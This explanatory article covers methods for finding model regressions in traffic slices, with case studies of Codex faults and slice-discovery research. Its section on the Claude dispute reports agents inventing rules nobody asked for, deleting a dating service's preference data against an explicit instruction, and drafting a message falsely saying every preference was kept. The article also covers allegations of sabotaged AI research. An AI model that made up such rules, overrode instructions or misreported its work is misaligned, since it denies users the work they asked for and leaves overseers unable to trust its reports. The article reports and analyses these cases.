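Suppose a provider logs ten attributes, each with five possible values. That makes 50 slices with one condition. With two conditions, there are 45 ways to choose the pair of attributes and 25 combinations of values for each pair, which gives 1,125 slices. In general, the number of slices with k conditions is C(10, k) × 5ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k attributes out of ten.

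| Conditions | Slices | Average requests per slice, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 1,125 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 787,500 | 320 |

Ten attributes with five values each define about 60 million slices (6¹⁰), because each attribute can take one of its values or stay open. Real logs have even more, since an attribute such as the customer or the individual machine has thousands of values. A computer can quickly check the 15,000 slices that fix exactly three attributes, but thousands of comparisons produce many false alarms, and the narrow slices soon hold too few failures to compare.

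Slice Finder and SliceLine, two published methods for finding slices on which a machine-learning model does badly, avoid checking most combinations. Both start with single conditions and add more one at a time. Adding a condition can never make a slice larger, so if engineers only care about slices with at least 1,000 requests, the search can skip all 45 pairs and 900 triples that contain a value occurring in only 500 requests. SliceLine also scores each slice on its error rate and size, calculates the best score that any narrower slice could reach, and skips the ones that cannot make the top of the list. Slice Finder stops adding conditions to a slice that is already clearly bad, so engineers see "chip type B" on the list without also seeing "chip type B in Europe" and "chip type B on Tuesdays".

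Some slices fail often under every version, so a search for regressions has to look for slices that got worse rather than slices that fail often. Coding tasks, for example, may fail 20% of the time under both versions. If both versions answered the same test questions, engineers can count only negative flips (questions the old version got right and the new one got wrong) as errors and search as before. In live traffic the two versions answer different requests, so the search has to compare failure rates. It can still skip slices that are too small, but it can't safely skip a slice because its failure rate hasn't changed, since that slice can contain one group that got worse and another that got better.

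All of this requires a log that records which replies failed. Logs for chatbots and coding assistants usually don't record this, so engineers need a substitute.

### OpenAI's Codex investigation of October 2025

Public complaints about Codex increased around September 15, 2025, when OpenAI launched the GPT-5-Codex model. According to Tibo, the Codex team saw no immediate sign of a problem in its own use of the product or in its top-line metrics. In late October, OpenAI still took a group of engineers off other work for a week to come up with possible causes and confirm or reject each one.

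The team used hourly user retention, a measure of whether people keep using the product, in place of a failure label. It trained models to predict retention from request attributes, including the language model, Codex version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription plan. Such a model can use many attributes together, so if it predicts lower retention on one kind of hardware, that hardware is worth testing directly. The team also ran evaluations on every hardware type and noticed slight performance issues on some older machines. The retention analysis gave this finding some support, and OpenAI removed the machines from the fleet.

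Retention is a crude signal. People stop using a coding assistant when they take a break or finish the job, and a bad reply can keep them using it longer. The agreement between the two methods is therefore stronger evidence than the retention result alone. But OpenAI gave no figures for either method, so we can't tell how many complaints the old hardware explains.

Most of the other findings seem to have come from reading individual conversations and code. OpenAI released a new version of Codex's feedback command the day after it announced the investigation. Users could label a conversation as good or bad and describe the problem, and engineers could trace the conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. The team was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day.

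One early theme in these reports was compaction, the step that replaces a long history with a summary. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell with the number of compactions in a session, and a growing share of sessions used it. Part of any decline may therefore have come from a change in the mix of traffic. OpenAI changed the program so that it no longer wrote summaries of summaries, and added a warning advising users to start new conversations.

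OpenAI also found a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model normally works with, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-reply. In one example, an explanation of some code begins in English and ends in Korean. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The check for unexpected characters that Anthropic adopted after its own TPU fault would probably catch this bug, but engineers would still have to find the cause.

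The team also looked at these:

| What the team examined | What it found |
|---|---|
| File edits | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which can lose work if something interrupts it |
| Response times | Codex had become faster overall, but the model sometimes retried a task with ever longer time limits |
| Login checks | A cache worked less often than expected, which could add 50 milliseconds to a request |
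| Over 100 code changes to the API and its libraries | Two extra line breaks around the list of tools, with no effect on performance |
| Every Codex version from 0.40 on | No loss of quality, and about 10% fewer tokens from version 0.45 |
| Two months of prompt changes, and web search | No regression |
| Errors in setting the working folder | No change |
| Users' setups | More external tools over time, although simple setups did best in evaluations |

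OpenAI found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. It concluded that users had experienced a combination of changes in behaviour over time and several smaller faults. That may well be right, but the list of faults is weaker evidence for it than it appears. A good team that searches a system this complicated for a week will find faults even when nobody is complaining. To link these faults to the complaints, OpenAI would have to show that the faults began or grew at about the time the complaints did, and it published no dates for most of them.

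The audit that removed more than 60 feature flags was useful whatever the cause, because each removed flag is one fewer attribute to search and can't combine with anything else.

### A Codex fault that depended on the user's computer

The team's search missed a fault that was in Codex at the time. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the outside developer johnzfitch traced it to a security measure that OpenAI added to the code on September 30, 2025. The first affected version, 0.43, came out the next day.

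When Codex runs a command, such as a Python script, the command normally inherits the settings of the user's computer. One of these, called LD_LIBRARY_PATH on Linux, lists folders where programs should look for shared libraries. Attackers can misuse such settings to make a program load malicious code, so the new measure deleted them as Codex started. As a result, scripts that Codex launched could not find the fast math libraries or the GPU software. They usually fell back on slower code rather than crashing, so Codex seemed slow to the user.

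Most users noticed nothing, because their libraries were in standard locations. The fault mainly affected people with NVIDIA's GPU software, some installations of the Conda package manager, shared scientific computers or custom libraries. In johnzfitch's test, a matrix calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, a difference of about 11 times. He says some GPU work was 100 to 300 times slower, but gives no timings.

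He reported this to OpenAI on January 8, 2026, and the company merged a fix the next day, a hundred days after the first affected release. His page is partly an advertisement for his own skills, but OpenAI's records support the main points. In the notes to its *fix*, OpenAI accepts that users had legitimate reasons to want these settings passed on and that losing them could slow programs significantly. It had added the measure as a precaution, not in response to a known security problem. The deleted code shows that debug builds, the versions programmers compile for testing, skipped the measure, so a developer trying to reproduce the problem in one would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI's release notes for version 0.80 describe slowdowns of more than ten times and thank johnzfitch.

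This can't be the whole explanation, although the title of his page suggests that it was the cause OpenAI had been looking for. Complaints had increased around September 15, two weeks before the measure existed, and a slow script is a different problem from a model that writes worse code. Neither he nor OpenAI estimated how many people the measure affected.

The October search still missed the bug, although the team evaluated every version from 0.40 on, including the first faulty one, and moved OpenAI's staff onto the same setup as customers. Neither step would help unless a test machine kept its libraries in an unusual place and the task needed them. The retention models included the Codex version as an attribute, but from 0.43 on every user had the faulty code and only a few had the symptom.

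A company wouldn't normally log where a user keeps libraries, and customers might reasonably object if it did. Logging might not have helped here anyway. The measure cleared the setting before most of Codex's logging had started, so a log would probably have shown it as empty for everyone, including users who had set it correctly.

### Faults that need several conditions at once

The Codex fault occurred only with a release build, a recent version, an unusual library folder and a task that used it, all together. Even when a provider logs every relevant attribute, a fault like that is hard to find by checking one attribute at a time.

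Suppose each request has ten independent attributes, each with five equally common values, and a fault occurs only when three of the attributes each have a particular value. The fault affects 0.8% of requests and doubles their failure rate from 5% to 10%. In a slice defined by one of the three values, one request in 25 has the fault, so the slice's failure rate is 5.2%. The rate is 6% in a slice defined by two of the values and 10% in a slice defined by all three. An engineer who scans the 50 single values will see three of them at 5.2% and may not look further, since other values could easily differ by that much through chance. A search of all 15,000 triples would include the right one, but the engineer would still have to distinguish it from false alarms.

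Some attributes also need the right cut-off. Anthropic's idle-session bug of March 2026 affected sessions left alone for more than an hour. Investigators can compute the gap between messages from a log with the time of each message, but they have to think of doing so, because a table of failure rates by hour of day or by session length doesn't show it.

### The dispute over Claude and machine-learning work

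People who suspect a fault usually have a theory about whom it affects, and they choose which slice of the data to look at based on that theory. In late November 2026, developers began to post that Claude was sabotaging machine-learning projects. RBC-Ukraine, citing TechCrunch, reports that Pietro Skirano, a start-up founder, claimed Claude models tried to sabotage AI research at every stage and then admitted their mistakes without explaining them. A Reddit user believed that Anthropic had programmed Claude to refuse to build anything that might compete with it.

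Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes two cases in more detail. The artist Astropulse, who makes image models for pixel art, posted pictures from a model that Claude had helped him build. After 24,000 training steps it still drew broken figures, while a model he had built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon drew clean ones after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored explicit instructions, slowed his training runs and left out most of the high-resolution examples. None of this had happened with an earlier, smaller model he made.

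The other case came from Keeper, a dating service. Its chief executive, Jake Kozloski, asked Neon to audit the company's code for sabotage by Claude. Neon reported that Claude had added rules to ignore members' preferences about skin tone and had deliberately damaged a model that estimates IQ. Kozloski then published a timeline from the company's records. On October 20, Keeper's head of machine learning told Claude to keep every preference unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. An hour later, one of Claude's helper agents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside, and half an hour later another did the same with skin tone. On October 22, Claude told an engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay. Its review agent said a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted them. On November 19, Claude drafted a message saying every preference was included, and eleven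 minutes later it noted that one in seven sampled members had no usable preferences about looks.

By Keeper's count, about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost all of those preferences. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so someone who asked for light skin and blue eyes lost the preference for blue eyes as well.

Edwin Arbus, who speaks for Anthropic to its users, replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed part of the behaviour to "excess caution". In a long task, Claude may make up rules for itself and keep following them when they no longer serve the request. Infobae reports that Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its internal work, and that the company advises users to ask Claude to review its self-imposed rules and drop any it doesn't need. RBC-Ukraine adds that, according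 to Arbus, the problem is not limited to machine-learning research.

Users had good reason to suspect something worse, because Anthropic had built hidden limits on language-model development into Fable 5 in June 2026. According to the model's system card, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, steer the model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal calculations (a steering vector), or apply a small piece of extra training. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent as many requests as the average customer, more than 30% of their requests would have been affected. The real share was probably lower, since AI developers tend to be heavy users, but it would still have been far above 0.03%.

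In an explanation that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner. The company replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Infobae reports that Anthropic withdrew the hidden limits on June 10, two days after introducing them. Arbus acknowledged in November that hiding them had been wrong.

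Fable 5.2, the current model when the new complaints began, has a different kind of limit. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that it had held back the model's training in a few areas, including designing language models and writing fast code for AI chips, so that the model performs at about the level of Opus 5.5 in those areas. Anthropic also said that it does not weaken related abilities while the model is serving users, apart from openly passing a few topics to Opus 5. These limits could make Fable 5.2 disappointing for some research, but they wouldn't make it disobey instructions about pixel art.

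Breunig, who runs an AI company, found no evidence that others could check, such as full session records or a repeatable experiment. He had seen similar behaviour when he ran unusual experiments with Claude, which could react to a passing remark by changing several variables in the next run without telling him. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed this, and he had seen the same fault in GPT and GLM models. He also warns against asking a model why it did something, because it will almost always apologise to an angry user, even when its choice was good. The same caution applies to Keeper's audit, since Kozloski had told Neon what to look for.

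Although Neon summarised Keeper's timeline, it is better evidence than the audit. It appears to show agents overriding a clear instruction, and Kozloski has every right to object. But the code change lists Opus 5.5 as a co-author, not one of the Fable models that people suspected of hidden limits, and a dating service is hardly a rival to Anthropic. One helper's label became a rule that another agent was still applying a month later, which is close to what Arbus described. The choice of rule probably came from Claude's training, so excess caution and imposed values could both be part of the explanation.

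If Claude sabotages machine-learning work, it should fail more often on that work than on other tasks of the same length. If the failures instead come from rules that pile up during long tasks, the failure rate should depend on task length, not subject. People who do machine learning could easily mistake one cause for the other, as these invented figures show.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks | All tasks |
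|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (80% of tasks are long) | 4% fail | 20% fail | 16.8% fail |
| Everything else (20% of tasks are long) | 4% fail | 20% fail | 7.2% fail |

Here, machine-learning work does fail more than twice as often as other work, as a user might report, but the subject itself has no effect. Project size could explain Astropulse's experience, because his earlier project was smaller, but so could a hidden limit that applied only to larger models. One project of each kind isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

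Anthropic could make the comparison, because it has the sessions and knows which safeguards were active in each. Arbus asked affected users to send their session identifiers so that the company could check their cases, but the accounts of his replies contain no failure rates by subject or length. Until Anthropic publishes such rates, readers have only its word for its explanation, and the hidden limits in June made that word harder to accept. Even Anthropic's ordinary logs would not record the most useful attribute, the number of rules that Claude has invented for itself during a task. Those rules appear, if anywhere, in the text of the session, which a person or program would have to read to count them.

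## Automated methods for finding groups of failing requests

Logs have no column for some of the properties that determine who encounters a fault. Slice discovery methods look for these properties in the content of the requests. They need no list of attributes, only the requests and some record of which ones failed. Researchers have mostly developed these methods on image classifiers, so the results are only a rough guide for chatbots.

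### Domino and Spotlight

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step method for finding groups of inputs on which a model fails. Its motivating example is the X-ray model that missed collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. In such a case, there may be no record of which X-rays show a drain.

The program first turns every picture into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar pictures lie close together. For this, Domino uses models such as CLIP, which are trained on pictures paired with text and place both in the same space. An X-ray showing a chest drain should therefore lie near the words "chest drain".

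Next, the program sorts the pictures into groups by both content and error. It assumes that each group has a typical embedding, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of model predictions. A picture's score for a group is

size of the group × fit of the embedding × (share of the group with the same correct label × share with the same prediction)^γ,

and the picture most probably belongs to the group with the highest score. The setting γ controls how much errors count. Take an X-ray of a collapsed lung that the model called healthy, and two groups of equal size. The picture's embedding fits group A twice as well as group B. In A, half the patients have a collapsed lung and the model calls half of them all healthy. In B, both figures are 90%.

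| γ | Score for A | Score for B | Probability that the picture belongs to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 1 | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.81 | 62% |
| 3 | 2 × 0.25³ = 0.03 | 0.81³ = 0.53 | 94% |

A high γ gives groups in which nearly every picture shows the same error, but the pictures may have little else in common.

The last step is to describe each group in words. The program averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average embedding for the group's most common label, and picks the closest of several thousand phrases. Without the subtraction, the closest phrase for a group of missed collapsed lungs would probably be "collapsed lung".

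To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases, each with a dataset, a model and at least one weak slice that they already knew about. They used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created the weak slices by making a subgroup rare in the training data, by tying the answer to an irrelevant feature, or by giving a subgroup wrong labels. Where they trained a real model, they kept the case only if its accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the slice. (In other cases they simulated the model's errors.)

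Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It missed the rest, even though many of the slices were large and all matched a concept that people had already labelled. Its first choice of name for a slice was exactly right, or a synonym, in about 35% of cases. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

An earlier method, *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021), searches the model's internal representation of the data for one region where errors are large, rather than dividing up the whole dataset. An example at distance d from the centre of the region gets the weight 1 − τd², or zero if that is negative. The program moves the centre and adjusts τ to make the weighted average error as large as possible. The total weight must stay above a minimum, or the region would shrink to the single worst example. To find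 another region, the program discounts the errors it has already covered and searches again.

Spotlight searched 20,000 Amazon reviews for groups on which a sentiment classifier had high error. The first group it found contained reviews in Spanish, which the classifier, trained on English sentences, consistently called negative. A search over recorded attributes would have missed this group because the reviews were not labelled by language. Reading the reviews with the largest errors would not have helped either, because almost all of those had the wrong sentiment label, such as a complaint with a four- or five-star rating.

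The minimum region size is a problem for confined regressions. D'Eon and colleagues tried regions of 0.1% to 10% of the data, couldn't see what the examples in the smallest ones had in common, and settled on 5% for text. If 1% of requests always fail and the rest fail 5% of the time, a region of 5% that contains the whole slice has a failure rate of 24%. That is high enough to notice, but four out of five requests in the region are unrelated to the fault. If the slice failed only 10% of the time, the region's failure rate would be 6%.

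Both methods find where a model is weak. Engineers could adapt Domino to look for groups with many negative flips instead, by replacing its label and prediction with the old and new versions' results on the same question. Someone would first have to mark both answers.

### Whether people can use the groups

A group of failures is only useful if an engineer can work out what the failures have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 people and a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. They used 40 slices from Domino and from PlaneSpot, a similar method that co-author Gregory Plumb had helped develop. For comparison, participants also saw random samples of the model's mistakes. For each slice, a participant described a kind of photograph on which the model did badly, such as stop signs in snow.

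The team then checked all 180 descriptions against other photographs. For each description, they used CLIP to find photographs that seemed to match, confirmed up to 40 by hand, and compared the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the same object. They counted a description as correct if accuracy on the matching photographs was lower by more than a set threshold. These samples are so small that if the true accuracies were 50% and 70%, the measured gap could easily be 11 or 29 points by chance.

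Participants were more likely to write a correct description for slices from Domino or PlaneSpot than for random mistakes. But different people often described the same slice differently, so at least some of them were wrong if the slice had a single cause.

Johnson and colleagues also found no significant link between how many photographs in a slice fitted a description and whether the description was correct. A slice contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often the model succeeds on similar photographs. For example, if 18 of 20 missed stop signs are on city streets, but so are 90% of all stop signs in the data, the model is no worse there than elsewhere. Many earlier evaluations had treated a group's coherence as a sign that the method worked.

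Domino's test avoids this mistake by using slices that are known to be weak. But as Johnson and colleagues point out, it can only measure whether a method finds groups that somebody has already labelled, while real users are looking for unlabelled ones.

### Descriptions written by a language model

A language model can write the descriptions instead of picking them from a list. *CASPER* summarises LADDER (2025), which does this for image models. LADDER compares the average embeddings of correctly and wrongly classified pictures, retrieves sentences that match the difference, and asks a language model to suggest which attribute the classifier wrongly relies on. It then treats pictures without that attribute as a possible weak slice, and anyone can check whether the classifier does worse on them. This check matters because models that describe groups of failures often produce nonsense, as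 Johnson and colleagues note.

The same approach could compare replies from two versions of a chatbot. Engineers would show a model 50 replies from each version and ask for 20 possible differences. A second model, not told which version wrote each reply, would then check each description against 500 fresh replies from each version. Suppose "contains a word in another language" fits 12 of the new version's replies and one of the old version's. If both versions were equally likely to produce such replies, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 300 tries. But with 20 descriptions, the chance that at least one shows such a split by luck is up to 7%.

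Rare differences are unlikely to reach the list. The Codex fault that made the model switch languages affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. If it had affected 0.25% of replies, a sample of 50 would include an example only 12% of the time, and the model can't describe a difference that isn't in its sample. Engineers could show it more replies, or only pairs of replies that differ a lot.

### Finding slices in the logs of coding agents

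CASPER, from the University of Ottawa and Huawei Canada, groups tasks by how an AI agent went about them rather than by subject. It is meant to make regression tests cheaper. After a change, engineers can run a few tasks from each group, then spend the rest of their budget on the groups where performance seems to have got worse.

The team tried it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from 12 Python projects. An agent gets a description of a fault and has to fix the code, and the project's own tests decide whether it succeeded. From the log of each attempt, CASPER calculates ten numbers, which it calls behavioural signals. They include:

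- the share of steps that the agent spent testing its work
- the share of those tests that failed
- how often the agent jumped between stages, such as reading the code, editing it and testing it
- how much it concentrated its edits on one file
- how closely it followed the order of work in its instructions
- the share of the files changed in the accepted fix that the agent also changed.

An evolutionary search then divides the tasks into slices. It starts with around a hundred random divisions of all 500 tasks. In each round it combines pairs of divisions, moves a few tasks between slices, and keeps the divisions that do best on three measures: whether the tasks in a slice mostly succeed or mostly fail, how similar those tasks' signals are, and how different the slices are from one another. After 5,710 to 9,423 rounds, the program chooses a division that balances the three measures. The slices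 contained 5 to 19 tasks each.

After a change, CASPER runs one to four tasks from each slice on the new version. Classifiers trained on other changes use the difference in failure rate and the share of the slice's tasks that were run to predict whether the slice got worse, improved or stayed the same. CASPER puts the slices predicted to have got worse at the top of its list, and orders them by how much the agent's behaviour shifted towards or away from the patterns associated with failure.

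On average, 97 to 98% of the tasks in a CASPER slice had the same result, compared with 74 to 84% for two standard clustering methods. This comparison slightly favors CASPER, because its search uses the results to build the slices, while the clustering methods use only the signals. All three methods are designed to group tasks with similar signals. On that measure, CASPER did better than both clustering methods on two of the three sets of logs and worse than one of them on the third.

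The ranking test covered four changes. The last three columns of the table measure how early the slices that got worse appear in the list, and higher values are better.

| Change | Tasks solved, before and after | Slices that got worse | Random order | CASPER, 1 task per slice | CASPER, 4 tasks per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 | 56.4%, 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
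| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 71.4%, 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| New wording on how to submit a fix | 56.4%, 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| New format for commands | 37.8%, 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

CASPER beat random order every time, although with one task per slice the advantage was small for the two model changes. Testing four tasks from each of the 52 slices takes 208 runs, or 42% of the full test set. The team tried 12 variants of the ranking and reported the best for each change, which somewhat inflates the results. But with four tasks per slice, even the average variant scored 28 to 45% above random order.

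A bigger problem is that CASPER counts a slice as worse if its failure rate rises at all, so one extra failure is enough. If the old version solved all six tasks in a slice, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing on a second attempt with nothing changed, the slice has a 47% chance of counting as worse (1 − 0.9⁶). The team set the temperature to 0 to limit randomness, but that doesn't remove it entirely.

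If the old version failed every task in a slice, that slice can't get worse. Nearly all of CASPER's slices are almost entirely successes or almost entirely failures, so an engineer could beat random order by starting with the slices the old version solved. The paper compares CASPER only with random order, so it is unclear how much the behavioural signals add to this simple rule.

CASPER also needs data that a provider doesn't have for ordinary traffic, including a test of whether each task succeeded and, for one of the signals, the accepted fix. Its output is a ranked list of slices without descriptions, so an engineer who learns that slice 31 got worse still has to work out why tasks with similar patterns of testing and editing got worse together.

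### Predicting which answers will get worse

If a program could predict which individual replies an update would make worse, a provider could send those requests to the old version without having to find groups of failing requests. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that could predict this in six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code.

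Some of the signals these methods use come from only one version of the model, such as the new model's confidence in its answer. Others compare the old and new models. In the simplest comparison, both models read the same finished reply, and the method measures how much probability each gives to its tokens. If the old model gives very low probability to the new model's reply, the update has changed how the model responds to that request.

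Sheng and Lu scored each signal by AUC, the measure used earlier for the X-ray models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On MMLU-Pro, the larger of the two multiple-choice tests, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on the questions that the old model had answered correctly. In real use, nobody knows which questions the old model got right. Over all questions, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong, which can't regress.

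For code and harder mathematics, comparing the old and new models more often added useful information, but no signal was best for every task or update, and combining several rarely beat the best one alone. On multiple-choice questions, low confidence from the old model was a good predictor that the update would lose a correct answer, but it was a weaker predictor in mathematics and an unreliable one in code.

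The 10% trial mentioned earlier, which sent the riskiest requests back to the old model, shows how much such a signal helps in practice. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Update and test | Regressed answers | Caught by comparing versions | Caught by the new model's confidence | Correct new answers lost when comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school mathematics | 45 | 12 | 18 | about 16 |
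| Llama 3 to 3.1, short programs | 26 | 8 | 4 | about 8 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming problems | 17 | 5 | 0 | about 2 |

Comparing the versions caught about three times as many regressed answers as choosing 10% of requests at random, which would catch about a tenth of them. But in the first trial it also discarded more correct answers than it rescued. The only clear gain comes from 17 regressed answers, and Sheng and Lu picked the signals after seeing the results. A provider would have to pick a signal in advance, and no signal works everywhere.

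### Traffic without correct answers

The methods described so far, apart from the comparison of replies, depend on knowing which answers are wrong. Most requests to a chatbot have no correct answer to check against. A provider can use a language model to grade the replies, but then the search may find the grader's mistakes rather than the model's. Suppose 5% of replies are bad, and the grader correctly judges 90% of the good replies and 90% of the bad ones. It marks 14% of replies as bad, and about two thirds of those are actually good. If the grader often misjudges replies on certain subjects, such as poetry or Lithuanian, a program that clusters errors will report those subjects as the model's weak spots.

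Changes in traffic also make groups hard to track over time. A cluster of tax questions in April may be almost empty by June, and a new product can bring in requests unlike any the program has grouped before. If engineers rerun the clustering every week, they can't compare failure rates from week to week because the groups change. If they keep the old groups, new kinds of request end up in whichever group is nearest. CASPER avoids this by using a fixed set of tests, but the team still retuned the search for each set of logs.

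Clustering by content also fails when the cause lies in the server. Suppose a faulty server pool receives 0.8% of requests, whatever their subject, and half of its replies are bad instead of 5%. The failure rate then rises from 5% to 5.36% in every cluster, so none stands out. Comparing failure rates by pool would reveal the fault, but this requires a record of which pool handled each request. Clustering by content helps only when content affects where a request is sent, as length does, or how the fault appears, as the number of tokens in a Lithuanian reply might.

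### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

A provider can avoid some of these problems by running the old and new versions on the same sample of recent prompts and clustering the differences between their replies. It doesn't need correct answers to detect a change. Because both versions get the same prompts, a shift in traffic can't cause a difference. The provider can use a new sample every week, since no comparison depends on earlier ones. The grader's biases also matter less, because a grader that always scores Lithuanian replies too low does so for both versions.

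For each prompt, a program can subtract the embedding of the old reply from that of the new one, then cluster the differences. Replies that have become shorter, or have started to switch languages, should then fall into groups whatever their subject. Single differences are mostly noise, because even one version gives different replies to the same prompt, but averaging reduces the noise. If the random part of each difference has a length of 1 and points in no particular direction, averaging over 100 pairs reduces it to about 0.1, so a consistent shift of 0.3 would stand out.

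That calculation holds only if the engineers chose the 100 pairs without looking at their differences. A clustering program groups pairs whose differences point the same way, so every cluster will show a consistent shift even when the two versions are identical. Engineers can guard against this by running the old version twice and clustering the differences between the two runs too. They should also test each group on fresh prompts before accepting it as real.

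Sheng and Lu's results give some support for comparing versions directly. On MMLU-Pro, a measure of how much the probabilities of the answer options had changed scored 0.67 to 0.77 over all questions, compared with 0.59 to 0.63 for the new model's confidence. The change measure can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. It can't do much better, because a changed answer may have gone from wrong to right, or from one wrong option to another. Measures of change did less well on written solutions and programs, where many did about as well as guessing.

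Replaying prompts also has limits. A user's twentieth message in a conversation is sent with 19 replies from the old version, and the new version might have taken the conversation elsewhere. To replay the work of an agent that edits files or sends messages, engineers have to rebuild its environment, as SWE-bench does. A replay would have missed the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour of inactivity, unless engineers had reproduced the pause. A replay will also miss a fault in the production servers if the test servers work properly. To find such a fault, engineers have to send the same prompts to different servers instead of different versions.

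Somebody still has to decide whether each change is for the worse, since a group of shorter replies may be an improvement. Reading 20 pairs from each of 30 groups means 600 pairs, or a few days' work. Participants in Johnson and colleagues' study often disagreed about the same slice, so it would be sensible to have two people describe each group separately and then test both descriptions on new prompts.

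## How much data a small group needs, and the cost of testing many groups

Engineers who suspect that a slice got worse, because of a pattern in the logs or a cluster of odd replies, still have to test whether it did. In the earlier example, the slice makes up 1% of traffic and its failure rate rises from 5% to 10%. If each version handled 100 requests from this slice, the old one would fail about 5 times and the new one about 10. But even if the versions were equally good, the new one would have at least five more failures about 7% of the time, so a difference of that size in 100 requests is only weak evidence that the slice got worse.

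### The sample-size formula

Select Statistics, a consultancy, gives the usual formula for comparing two failure rates:

n = (zα + zβ)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

- n is the number of requests needed from each version.
- p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates under the old and new versions. The term p(1 − p) measures how much single results vary, and it is largest when half of all requests fail.
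- zα depends on the significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm that engineers accept when nothing has changed. For 5% it is 1.96.
- zβ depends on the statistical power, which is the probability that the test detects a regression of this size when there is one. For 80% it is 0.84.

For the 1% slice, (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.84, the variation is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.05², or 0.0025. So n is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives 435.

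Only one request in 100 belongs to the slice, so each version has to handle about 43,000 requests to collect 430 from it. Detecting the regression from the overall rate alone takes about 70 times as many requests. By the dilution formula, that rate rises only from 5.00% to 5.05%, so n becomes 7.84 × 0.0954 / 0.0005², or about 3 million per version.

The size of the regression matters a great deal, because the difference between the rates is squared.

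| Slice's failure rate rises from 5% to | Requests in the slice, per version | Total requests, per version | Total if engineers watch only the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8,200 | 820,000 | 75 million |
| 7.5% | 1,470 | 147,000 | 12 million |
| 10% | 430 | 43,000 | 3 million |
| 20% | 73 | 7,300 | 340,000 |

A provider that already knows the old failure rate from months of traffic needs to sample only the new version. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses the same figures, a known baseline of 5% and a rise of 5 points, and calculates that 185 items are needed. This method needs less data but has the weakness of any before-and-after comparison, which is why Google recommends a side-by-side control.

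When a test has too little data, finding no difference is very weak evidence that there is none. With 100 requests per version, the test would detect the rise from 5% to 10% only about 27% of the time. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how much the wording of instructions affects AI graders, reports that on three of its four tasks, roughly half of its individual measurements had too little data to detect an effect as large as the one they showed. An earlier version with three graders from one company had found that wording had no effect on judgements of factual accuracy, but that result did not hold with 24 graders.

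### False alarms across a thousand slices

These tests usually produce a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. Testing at 5% means raising an alarm when the p-value is 0.05 or less. If engineers test 1,000 healthy slices this way, they get about 50 false alarms. About half will look like improvements, which leaves about 25 apparent regressions to investigate, and one real fault would be hard to pick out among them.

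The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 slices, the level for each is 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. In the formula, zα rises from 1.96 to 4.06. The slice then needs (4.06 + 0.84)² × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 1,320 requests per version, three times as many as before.

Making the threshold a thousand times stricter only triples the data needed, because the probability of a large fluke falls very quickly as the sample grows. Each slice would need about 1,660 requests when testing the 15,000 three-condition slices counted earlier, and about 2,200 when testing a million.

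If a provider handles a million live requests a day and gives each version half of them, the 1% slice provides 5,000 requests per version daily, so collecting 1,320 for each takes a little over six hours.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, which is stricter than engineers usually need. They can accept investigating one healthy slice if the other 19 on their list are faulty. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results instead. One suitable use they gave was comparing two treatments across many subgroups of patients, which is much like comparing two versions of a model across many slices.

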